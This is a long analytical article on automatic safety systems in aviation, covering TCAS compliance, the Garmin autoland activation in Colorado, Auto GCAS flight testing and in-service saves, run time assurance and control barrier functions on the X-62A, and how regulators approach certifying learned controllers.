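If one crew in ten ignores its advisory, nearly three times as much risk remains as with full compliance. The true effect could be worse, because a crew may not just ignore TCAS but do the opposite of what it advises, as the Tupolev's crew did. An autopilot that reliably flew the advisory could remove most of this extra risk. But it would also fly the small number of advisories that cause a near collision, unless the crew saw the problem in time.

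Such a mode might not have saved the Tupolev. Its pilot switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second as the TCAS instruction to climb. To prevent the collision, the system would have had to take control from a pilot who was already flying by hand. Auto GCAS does this, but no airliner's collision avoidance system has that authority.

### The Colorado landing

In Colorado, an autoland system apparently took control of a King Air automatically, and the pilots chose to leave it on. According to a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, reported by AIN, the aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet on a flight from Aspen when it suddenly lost cabin pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The low pressure triggered the system, which selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the aircraft.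 The pilots were conscious throughout. The company said they let the system continue because of cloud, mountains, icing and the unexplained loss of pressure.

Other witnesses support the claim that the pilots were conscious. Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, told AIN that he heard someone report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that another pilot in the area recorded a crew member saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency.

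The claim that the system started automatically relies more heavily on the operator's account. It fits the design, since autoland can follow prolonged use of Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode, which reacts to low cabin pressure, according to The Air Current. But Garmin's first statement confirmed only that an activation had occurred. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA, which was investigating, would say little more than that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The lost communication is less alarming than it sounds, because the crew could not change frequency without cancelling the landing.

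Garmin and the FAA had certified the system for a different situation. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the system's safety case assumed a crew that could no longer fly. Survival is so unlikely in that situation that the regulators accepted a system less reliable than the automatic landing equipment on airliners. The King Air's flight manual limits autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Buffalo River relied instead on the captain's legal authority to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

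Whether the pilots chose well depends on the comparison behind the activation threshold, which is between the machine's chance of success and the human's. Suppose autoland fails once in 100 landings. That is far better than an unconscious crew could do. A healthy crew that would fail once in 1,000 landings would make its own risk ten times higher by leaving the system on. If icing and the loss of pressure had raised the crew's chance of failure to one in 20, leaving it on would cut the risk by four-fifths. Nobody has published figures for either side of that comparison, and the safe landing is weak evidence, because even a system that failed 19 times out of 20 would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one real-world activation ten months after that landing.

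The system's design made the pilots' choice harder than necessary. Buffalo River called it "binary (all-or-nothing)" because the pilots could not take back the radio and leave the system flying. According to The Air Current, the flight manual does not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again. The pilots had plenty of time to override the system, but may not have known about this limitation, which they needed to know to decide well. The Air Current also says that people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots if the landing had failed, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. Straub says Garmin is revisiting some of its assumptions.

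### The hardest moments with the least practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, objected to any arrangement that relies on a person to take over when automation fails. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies. By then the operator has lost much of the skill needed to handle them, because fine control and the ability to recall how the system behaves both depend on practice. She argued that an operator who has to take over needs more skill than normal, because something has usually gone wrong.

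Bainbridge also doubted that people could tell when to step in. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Manual operators at some plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over, but an emergency doesn't leave time for that. And if engineers install a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, checking its decisions as it makes them is, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task" for that person.

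The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits her description closely. Ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic at night, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped their protection against stalling. The pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. One of them held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

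Defenders of automated intervention can reply that her argument is mainly about machines that do the routine work. Auto GCAS leaves the flying to the pilot and acts only in the last seconds, so the pilot keeps his skills. This reply is good for pulling out of a dive but weaker for overrides, because hardly any pilots practise recognising a false fly-up and stopping it.

A more radical reply is to take the person out of the task. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy, told The Air Current that automating every part of a function is generally safer, because it reduces the errors that arise when people and machines share it. Computers already run many aircraft engines this way. Bainbridge would answer that designers make mistakes too, and that someone still has to deal with whatever they failed to foresee. Garmin's designers planned for a cockpit in which nobody could fly, but in the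 first emergency there were two pilots aboard who could.

She recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impossible. Instructors can't simulate faults that nobody has imagined, so she wanted them to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover. The most successful systems, she added, may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The Air Current found it unclear whether any aircraft operator had developed formal pilot training for autoland.

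## Testing the system and certifying parts that learn

Few pilots practise stopping a wrong fly-up, and a real one may leave them no time to stop it, so engineers have to find most faults before the system enters service. They need to show that it activates when the danger is real, does not activate when there is none, and does no harm when part of it fails. They need to test both protection and nuisance, because a system that pulled up every ten seconds would look perfect on the first and one that never activated would look perfect on the second. Neither test would show what happens when the navigation unit fails. Hobbs and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, such a failure could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

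The Auto GCAS team used separate blocks of flights to test collision avoidance over smooth ground and mountains, nuisance activations, and the integrity monitors (Skoog, 2009, *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*). The aircraft was to fly at speeds from 200 knots to its maximum, upright and inverted, in dives of up to 90 degrees.

The team simulated every run before flying it. Over smooth ground, the first recoveries were to begin with at least 4 seconds of time available. The crew would then repeat selected accident profiles with 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. The plan went no lower, although pilots in service accept a fly-up only when 1.5 seconds or less remain. Evidence about later activations over smooth ground therefore had to come mainly from simulation, and the flights were partly meant to check its accuracy.

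### What 1,670 fly-ups can show

According to Shapiro, the programme ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups "without a single failure". Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reports more than 1,600 fly-ups in over 141 flight hours, while Fabara reports more than 2,000 fly-ups for the same project.

A system with a clean record can still have a failure rate above zero. If each fly-up fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean record. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,670 fly-ups, it is 0.18 percent, or about one failure in 560. Fabara's count gives 0.15 percent, so the disagreement between the sources hardly matters.

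The assumption that the trials were independent matters much more. The team repeatedly flew similar profiles in the same aircraft, and software that succeeds once will usually succeed again under the same conditions. If the 1,670 fly-ups amounted to only 200 independent trials, the upper bound would be 1.5 percent. Fabara also reports that engineers later adjusted the trajectory predictions, the recoveries and the altitude buffers, so the version that reached the squadrons differed slightly from the one with the clean record.

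In *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes*, Cragg attributes to Skoog, the programme's test director, the claim that Auto GCAS is 98 percent effective. That figure probably describes what share of all crashes the system would prevent, when the total includes those in which it can't act, rather than the reliability of a fly-up once it starts. If 2 percent of fly-ups failed, the chance of 1,670 successes in a row would be practically zero.

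None of this puts an upper bound on the rate of false activations, which has to be estimated from hours of ordinary flying, not from the number of fly-ups. Even if the programme's 141 hours had included no false activations, the rule of three would exclude only rates above one in 47 hours. In the F-16 business case, one false activation every 210 hours was enough to cancel the whole saving if one in 1,000 false activations destroyed an aircraft. Excluding that rate would have taken about 630 hours without a false activation.

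### Light aircraft and the limits of flight testing

The FAA-sponsored work on light aircraft has the same difficulty, with far fewer flight hours. LeClair and colleagues describe a test aircraft in which NASA's ground collision software commanded a commercially available autopilot and autothrottle. The aircraft made 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. The system avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. They propose a certification route for single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds, but it is not FAA policy.

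They propose looser limits than those for airliners, borrowing from the rules for TCAS. The table shows how many event-free flight hours the rule of three would require for each limit, and ends with the airliner standard for a catastrophic failure.

| Event | Limit per flight hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation in cruise | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk near an airport | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
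| The same in cruise | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 airliners flying a total of 3.8 million hours a year would need about 790 years to reach 3 billion hours, and a single failure would restart the count. Flight testing alone can't establish such a low failure rate, so engineers have to combine it with other evidence.

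**Simulation** covers many more conditions. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA's software in more than 60,000 randomly varied situations and found that it prevented 98.5 percent of collisions. With so many runs, the random error is only about a tenth of a percentage point. The larger uncertainty is whether the simulated aircraft, autopilot and mix of situations match real ones, and more runs wouldn't reduce it.

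**Replay** tests the system against past events. Flying the profile of a past crash shows whether the system would have prevented it, though designers may have tuned the system on those accidents. Replaying ordinary flights shows how often the system would have interrupted a pilot who was in no danger. Hook and colleagues fed the software more than 3,000 hours of recorded positions from over 8,000 flights. The software would have activated unnecessarily in over 30 percent of the flights, especially near airports.

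That is roughly 0.8 affected flights per hour flown. The loosest limit LeClair and colleagues propose for nuisance activations is one in ten hours, for continuous low flying in mountains. Their own 53 test flights produced few nuisance activations, probably in part because they included much less of what ordinary pilots do. In the recordings, the software reacted to practice emergency landings and to touch-and-go landings, in which a pilot lands and immediately takes off again. At least one activation came from an error in the recorded altitude, so the true rate may be lower.

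A proof covers every situation that a mathematical model allows, including ones that no tester thought of. This is valuable because software faults don't occur at random, as failures of worn parts do. LeClair and colleagues note that a logic error can recur every time the right conditions arise, so thousands of successful runs may have missed those conditions. But the proof applies only to the model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the real aircraft differs significantly from that model.

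Tests have to measure protection per dangerous encounter, as Hook and colleagues did, rather than per flight hour. LeClair and colleagues would allow one failure to clear terrain per 1,000 flight hours, but American light aircraft had only about one fatal accident of any kind per 100,000 hours in 2019, so a system that never prevented a crash would easily meet that limit.

Another of their proposed rules has a similar flaw. It requires the system's chance of avoiding the ground to exceed the average pilot's chance of crashing. If the pilot would crash 10 percent of the time, a system that succeeded 11 percent of the time would pass, although the pilot succeeds 90 percent of the time. Elsewhere they correctly compare the system's chance of success with the pilot's.

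### Run time assurance, step by step

Testing is harder still when part of the system has learned its behaviour from data, because engineers can't trace each response to a rule that someone wrote. Run time assurance avoids having to verify that part. It works in four steps, many times a second:

1. The main controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts whether the vehicle would still have a safe way out after carrying out that command.
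3. A backup controller stands ready with a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already verified.
4. A switch passes the proposed command through if the monitor finds it safe, and otherwise selects the backup.

Suppose a neural network is driving a car towards a wall at 20 metres a second. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which would stop the car in 40 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, and between checks the network could accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. The car would then travel about 2 metres before the next check and, because it would be going slightly faster, need another 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller if the wall is less than about 43.2 metres away.

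The engineers showed that if a safe stop is possible now, it will still be possible at the next check, whatever the network does. Repeating the argument covers the whole journey. They did not have to work out why the network might accelerate, and they can retrain it without redoing the proof, provided that the car's brakes, acceleration and sensors stay the same.

An aircraft can't simply stop, so its backup manoeuvre must end in something it can keep doing, such as flying in a circle at a safe height. The monitor predicts the manoeuvre's path and checks it against the limits, as Auto GCAS checks a predicted path against the terrain.

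Hobbs and colleagues see this as a near-term route to certifying complex controllers, but not as a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself. A badly trained network could trigger the backup so often that the aircraft never finished its task. The proof also covers only the dangers that engineers specified, so a monitor designed to detect only walls won't brake for a pedestrian.

### Switching or correcting

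When Auto GCAS activates, it replaces the pilot's command entirely with the fly-up. An abrupt change is acceptable in an emergency, but a vehicle that operates near its limits for long periods could switch repeatedly between controllers, which wears out the moving parts and makes the ride rough. The alternative is a filter, such as Altunkaya and Özkol's controller for the F-16, that changes the command only as much as needed to keep it safe.

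Their rule was based on a control barrier function, a number that is positive when the vehicle is within its limits and zero at the boundary. In a simpler version, that number is *h*, the height above a minimum altitude, and the filter enforces:

*ḣ* ≥ −α*h*

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which the height changes, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The rule limits the rate of descent to α*h*. With α = 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres above the floor may descend at up to 100 metres a second, and one at 100 metres at up to 10. If the pilot at 100 metres asks for 30 metres a second, the filter reduces the rate to 10, but it leaves a request for 5 unchanged.

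A filter that makes the smallest correction at each instant can still cause a larger interruption overall. In the earlier example, an F-16 diving at 45 degrees descended at 141 metres a second, and a fly-up that began above 500 metres counted as a nuisance. With α = 0.1, the filter would start to act at about 1,410 metres. A larger α would delay the intervention, but the filter would then have to slow the descent more sharply. At that angle, a 5 g pull can reduce the rate of descent by only about 30 metres a second each second. This limits α to about 0.21, so the filter would first intervene at about 670 metres. For ground collision, a late and violent switch suits pilots better than this simple filter. A filter that also predicts the recovery could intervene later.

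### The tests on the X-62A VISTA

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size aeroplane, the X-62A VISTA. The aircraft is an F-16 modified for research, and its computers can run experimental flight control software. The flights took place at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, with a human pilot at the controls. The paper describes the system as also able to supervise AI, but no AI flew in these tests.

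Their system, called Guardrails, combines prediction with gradual intervention. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the smallest safety margin *h* along the predicted path. It then blends two commands:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

While the margin *h* is positive, the weight λ equals e<sup>−β*h*</sup>, where β is a positive setting. λ is therefore near 0 far from a limit and reaches 1 at the boundary. If the pilot asks for 0 g, the backup asks for 2 g and λ is 0.75, the aircraft gets 1.5 g. A smaller correction might also be safe, but Singletary and colleagues chose blending because calculating the smallest safe one from predicted paths takes too much computing for a model as complex as an aircraft's.

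In five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits at 14 test points.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for much more than 4 g | The measured load passed the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed towards the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed inside, but bobbed up and down near the limits |
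| A boundary on the map (geofence) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross |
| Several limits at once | Made repeated attempts over ten minutes | The boundary and floor held, again with slight excesses of g |

Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 points, but this counts small excesses of g as passes. They had capped the g that the computer commanded rather than the g the aircraft reached, and the real controls responded in a more complicated way than their model assumed. A lower cap would probably have prevented the excesses. The bobbing happened because the pilot kept some control near the limits, and giving the backup more authority would have reduced it. Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests.

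With only 14 test points, even a perfect record leaves a failure rate of up to 19 percent reasonably possible. The flights also used an imaginary floor more than three miles up, so they show that the method works on a real jet, but not that it could replace Auto GCAS near the ground. Singletary runs 3Laws, which sells this kind of safety technology, so independent tests would be useful.

### Two different jobs for AI

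An AI can fly the aircraft while a simple safeguard supervises it, or it can be the safeguard that decides when to take control from someone else. Machine-learning agents have already flown the X-62A, including in close dogfights against a human pilot in an F-16, as part of a project that made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). If a verified monitor supervises such an agent, a bad command triggers a backup manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft safe from the dangers the monitor covers.

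When the AI decides whether to intervene, its mistakes are false activations or missed detections. A simple monitor could limit the harm of a false activation, for example by blocking a pull-up into another aircraft. It couldn't do much about missed detections, because a monitor that reliably noticed every danger the AI had missed could do the job without the AI. The proof behind run time assurance doesn't apply either, because it relies on engineers having verified the part that decides whether to intervene.

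Regulators accept automatic intervention itself, and LeClair and colleagues point out that light aircraft already have certified envelope protection and emergency autoland. A learned controller under a rule-based safeguard is the easier of the two arrangements to approve, because regulators know how to check the part that keeps the aircraft safe. The standards body ASTM International describes this arrangement in F3269, its standard practice for using run time assurance to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. NASA intended its ground collision software to follow this standard. A manufacturer that follows it would still need the regulator's approval for the particular aircraft.

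A learned safeguard has no comparable route to certification. LeClair and colleagues mention a model trained on large data sets as one possible way to choose an escape manoeuvre, but their case for certification depends on logic that testers can check against clear rules.

The FAA and EASA are both proceeding in stages. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates AI that finishes learning before approval from AI that keeps learning in service, and recommends gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their oversight, but excludes systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. A learned system that took over from an unconscious pilot would probably fall outside EASA's 2024 guidance,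 because nobody aboard could oversee it.

Excluding systems that learn in service keeps test evidence usable. A network that stops learning before approval is the same system on every flight, so results from simulation, replay and flight tests still apply to it. If it changed itself after each flight, the next flight would use an untested version.

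## Checking the result in service

Flight tests could not show how many real emergencies Auto GCAS would meet in service, or how squadron pilots would fly once they had it. The U.S. Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014 and credited it with two saves within four months. Investigators count a fly-up as a save if they judge that the aircraft would have crashed without it. Some pilots might have recovered unaided, so the count is always partly an estimate.

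### How a fly-up becomes a save

An investigator can start from the recorded data on the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, the pilot's control inputs, and the moment the fly-up began. Comparing the position with the true terrain shows whether the ground was in the way. If it was not, the fly-up was a false activation. The investigator then projects the path the aircraft would have followed if the pilot had left the controls alone. If that path hits the ground, the threat was real, but the fly-up was a save only if the pilot would not have pulled up in time, which the recorded data cannot establish.

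*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) lists the Arizona dive as the fourth confirmed save. The case is strong because the trainee was unconscious when the fly-up began. But unconscious pilots sometimes wake in time. On 8 December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out in a hard turn in an F-16 without Auto GCAS. *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (NOWnews, 2026) reports that the aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's repeated calls woke him, and that he flew home. If Auto GCAS had pulled the aircraft up a second before he woke, the air force would probably have counted a save.

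The first save, in November 2014, is harder to judge. The pilot was diving steeply to fire his gun at a ground target, and Air Force Magazine reports that he was conscious enough to help. He pulled 7 g, more than the system's 5 g, and recovered 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the fly-up alone would have achieved. (The same article quotes Amy Burns, the programme manager, as saying he recovered at just over 500 feet, and doesn't explain the difference.) The fly-up may have alerted him, or he may have been about to pull up anyway.

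Burns answers that the system waits until a pilot could no longer recover alone. The team designed it to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of time available, well under the 1.5 seconds that pilots accept. But the system calculates time available for a 5 g pull, and a pilot can pull harder. In the 45-degree dive used earlier, at 200 metres a second, a 5 g pull-up needs about 290 metres of height and a 7 g pull-up about 195. The difference gives the pilot another two-thirds of a second, or roughly 0.9 to 1.5 seconds in all. Low-altitude training allows three-quarters of a second for a pilot to react, so an attentive pilot could, in principle, still recover alone after the point at which the system activates. Few attentive pilots get that low by accident, so Burns is right about most cases, though not necessarily all.

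A fairer count would give each fly-up partial credit. If *h* is the chance that the pilot would have recovered unaided, the fly-up saved 1 − *h* aircraft on average. Suppose that in seven of 11 credited saves the pilot was unconscious, with a 10 percent chance of waking in time, and that in the other four he was conscious, with a 50 percent chance of pulling up. The system would then have saved an average of 7 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 = 8.3 aircraft. Those chances are invented, and a real estimate would need an investigator to judge every case.

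The official count of saves can also be too low. A pilot who sees the chevrons closing on his head-up display and pulls up before the system acts may owe his life to it, but nobody records a save because no fly-up occurs.

### The count against the forecast

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory gives no date for the total but was still publishing it in July 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, a figure that had not changed by August 2026. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither explains why their totals differ.

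An earlier count from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which has a firmer date, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. That is about 1.7 saves a year for almost six years, followed by only one or two more in the next six. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of two or fewer saves in those later six years would have been about 0.2 percent. Flying might have become much safer, but the published totals are more likely out of date. Lockheed Martin's account still describes the system's arrival on the F-35, planned for June 2019, as a future event.

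The original forecast was that the system would save 14 aircraft and 10 lives. Over the 14 years of F-16 service assumed in the business case, that is one aircraft a year. The system was well ahead of that pace in 2020, and even the totals published in 2026 are close to it.

The count of lives saved is already higher than the forecast because it includes everyone aboard the saved aircraft. The 34 earlier CFIT accidents that Fabara reported killed 0.71 people per aircraft. The forecast of 10 lives in 14 aircraft uses the same ratio, presumably to allow for crews who would have ejected or survived. At that rate, saving 11 aircraft would mean saving about eight lives.

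### Crash rates before and after

Colonel Mapes wanted to compare crashes per flight hour before and after the system entered service. That comparison is needed to show that fewer aircraft are hitting the ground, because saves alone can't show it. According to Air Force records, the F-16 fleet flew roughly 4.9 million hours between 1992 and 2004, so the 34 accidents give a CFIT rate of about 0.70 per 100,000 hours. This is somewhat higher than the F/A-18 rate that the business case used in its place.

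The Air Force doesn't appear to have published a matching rate for equipped aircraft. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the laboratory, claimed that the system had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the newer F-16s. The claim would be easy to test. At 300 hours a year each, 640 aircraft would have flown about 1.1 million hours by July 2020, and at the old rate about eight of them would have hit the ground. If none did, luck would be a very poor explanation, because the chance of that at the old rate is about 1 in 2,500.

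Such a test would also need a comparison group, because training, tactics and warning systems change over the years. The Air Force's older F-16s provided one until about 2020, when they were due to get Auto GCAS. If the CFIT rate fell only in the newer aircraft, the system would be the likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect, since the Air National Guard and the Reserve flew most of the older aircraft, and their pilots tend to be more experienced.

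Totals for all kinds of accident are much less useful. The U.S. military calls an accident Class A if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026), the Air Force's rate of Class A flight accidents in 2024 was its highest in a decade. In 2025 it had its fewest Class A accidents in a decade, and preliminary figures to late May 2026 show a further decline. Auto GCAS was in service throughout, so something else caused most of that change. The figures cover every aircraft type and every cause, including engine failures and accidents on the ground. They can show whether Air Force flying is becoming safer overall, but a drop of one or two F-16 crashes a year would be too small to detect in them.

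Little can be learned from the F-35's early record either. In about 2020, Asia Times reported that the system had not yet saved an F-35A, although 92 percent of those in the U.S. Air Force and Air National Guard had software that could run it. The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the service lives of more than 3,200 aircraft. If each aircraft flies 8,000 hours, that is about one collision per million hours, a seventh of the F-16's old rate. At that rate, a year or so without a save is unsurprising.

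### Crashes the system did not prevent

When an aircraft equipped with Auto GCAS flies into the ground, the accident board has to establish what state the system was in. It may have been switched off, inhibited by the landing gear, disabled by a fault or overridden, or it may have activated too late. Each of these has a different remedy. For example, training pilots won't fix a navigation data failure, and a system that is switched off gains nothing from a better algorithm.

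Captain Durwood Jones died when his Air National Guard F-16 crashed in Michigan on 8 December 2020. According to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*, he lost satellite tracking shortly after a night take-off, tried to realign his navigation system in flight and became disoriented. The investigation board listed fixation and the degraded GPS as contributing factors, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 245458*. It isn't clear that his aircraft had Auto GCAS. On an equipped aircraft, the same navigation fault might well have caused the integrity monitors to block a fly-up when he needed one, because the system depends on the data he was trying to restore.

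The same problem complicates claims about crashes in aircraft without Auto GCAS. On 6 January 2026 Taiwan lost an F-16V at night off its east coast. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, had radioed that his mission computer had malfunctioned and that he could not determine his altitude. Taiwan's air force pressed for faster installation. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that people should not blame the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes data from the mission computer and could not have worked without it.

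Two American F-16 pilots were killed in late 2014. One of them, Captain William Dubois, lost his bearings on a landing approach. A few weeks later, Auto GCAS saved another pilot over the Mediterranean, who wrote that the system might have prevented both deaths. It could have saved Dubois only if his landing gear was still up.

There is even less evidence about false and nuisance activations. No count of them in squadron service seems to be public. The system appears to have had faults, since Air Force Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* mentioned in 2016 that a test squadron was still testing fixes to "issues found in the field", without saying what they were. After more than a decade of service, outsiders still do not know the false activation rate that the business case needed.

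### What pilots say, and what they switch off

Interviews give indirect evidence of whether nuisance activations are a serious problem. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots for 20 to 60 minutes each, following an online survey, and looked for common themes in the transcripts. The pilots said they trusted the system because it had no false alarms, they had seen it work reliably in tests, and the chevrons let them anticipate when it would activate. Squadron pilots have usually not seen those tests.

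For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. They found that the pilots generally liked the system and trusted it about as much as it deserved. Pilots trusted it more when they heard it had saved lives, but they kept a "healthy skepticism". When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware, so the system's own faults may have done less harm to its reputation.

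Pilots also told Ho and colleagues that activations did not harm their reputations, which the researchers had not expected. This matters for the save count because a pilot who expected his squadron to think less of him after a fly-up would have a reason not to report it.

Neither set of interviews can establish how often pilots switch the system off. A simulator experiment reported in Cafarelli's *Effect of false alarm rate on pilot use and trust of automation* (1998) comes closer, although it used a different device, a missile warning sensor. U.S. Air Force F-16 pilots flew combat and non-combat missions with the sensor, which had two levels of automation and was tested at three false alarm rates. As false alarms increased, pilots trusted the sensor less, preferred the lower level of automation, reacted more slowly to its alerts and were hit by more missiles.

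But the pilots didn't turn the sensor off. Even those who expressed little trust in it preferred some automation to none, which Cafarelli attributed to the difficulty and danger of the task. This counts against the test pilot's prediction that one false fly-up would make other pilots switch off Auto GCAS. The comparison has limits, because a false missile warning doesn't take over the controls, and a pilot on a simulated combat mission expects missiles. Few pilots expect to fly into the ground, so they may see less risk in switching Auto GCAS off.

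In Cafarelli's study, false alarms led pilots to avoid the higher level of automation, even though it improved survival in the scenarios she tested. A programme that set the level of automation according to pilots' preferences could therefore result in more deaths.

### Does protection invite riskier flying?

A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely and lose some of the safety the brakes provide. Researchers call this risk compensation. Auto GCAS could encourage it because the chevrons show the pilot how near he is to the last safe moment. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot in a dogfight could use them to fly closer to the ground than he would have dared before. The field study also found that the cue could change how pilots fly on operations. Neither source includes measurements of pilots flying lower.

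The change in behaviour would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. If the system prevents 98 percent of crashes, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many otherwise fatal situations for as many to die as without it. That multiple falls if pilots fly just as boldly when the system isn't working. It is about 11 if faults disable the system for 7 percent of dangerous flying, and between four and five if pilots switch it off for a fifth of that flying.

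Flying by the chevrons is also dangerous because they depend on the same terrain map and navigation data as the fly-up. If the map puts a ridge 40 metres too low, a pilot who judges his height by eye will probably notice the ridge, but one who relies on the chevrons will fly towards it with too little margin. The fly-up will start late for the same reason.

Riskier flying would also make the system look better. If pilots got into twice as many dangerous situations, both the saves and the crashes the system failed to prevent would double. Comparing the rate of saves with the old crash rate helps check for this. Ten saves in about 1.1 million hours come to 0.9 per 100,000 hours, slightly above the earlier rate of 0.70 crashes. But some of the credited pilots would have recovered anyway, and with only ten events the true rate of saves could be between about 0.4 and 1.6. These figures make a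 fourfold increase in danger unlikely but can't rule out a doubling.

A better test would use the recorders that aircraft already carry. Analysts could find the smallest time available on each low-level flight and compare the distribution of these values before and after the system was fitted. To isolate the effect of the chevrons, an air force could hide them in some squadrons for a few months. The fly-up would still protect those pilots, so the experiment would put few people at risk.

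### What to measure, and when to stop

Several militaries preparing to install Auto GCAS will have the chance to check its effect properly, because they could record how their pilots fly before the first aircraft is modified. That baseline can't be collected afterwards. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the U.S. Navy will fit the system to its Super Hornets and to the Growler, an electronic warfare version. Israel plans to fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that testing of new flight control software began in Taiwan after the United States released it in July 2026.

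Controlled flight into terrain is too rare for the Navy to judge the result by crashes alone, so it also has to measure more frequent events. The Super Hornet had lost one aircraft this way in 1.2 million flight hours, so by the rule of three it would take 3.6 million hours without another such loss to show that the rate had fallen.

| What to record | Result that should lead to a change |
|---|---|
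| Hours with the system working, switched off, inhibited or failed | Pilots switch it off regularly, or the monitors often disable it when nothing is wrong |
| Every fly-up, with flight data and an estimate of whether the pilot would have recovered | Many fly-ups interrupt pilots who were already pulling up |
| False activations per hour, and the harm each did | The rate approaches the level that would cancel the savings |
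| CFIT crashes per hour, with the state of the system in each | More crashes with the system working than its claimed effectiveness allows |
| Smallest time available on each low-level flight | Pilots fly closer to the ground after fitting than before |

People outside the programme should classify the fly-ups, using the same definitions in every service. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) found that the American services lacked standard procedures for reporting accidents. It also found that they missed chances to prevent accidents because they collected and analysed data poorly. It recommended a joint safety council with the authority to set common standards.

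Even a few crashes can test a claim that the system is highly effective. At the old CFIT rate, 640 F-16s would have about 13 dives in ten years that would be fatal without the system. If the system prevents 98 percent of those crashes, the chance of two or more is only about 3 percent. *F-16 collision avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) gave a figure of 90 percent before the system entered service, and at that effectiveness the chance is about 39 percent. Two crashes with the system working would therefore give an air force reason to doubt the 98 percent claim and look for the cause, but not to withdraw a system that had prevented the other 11.

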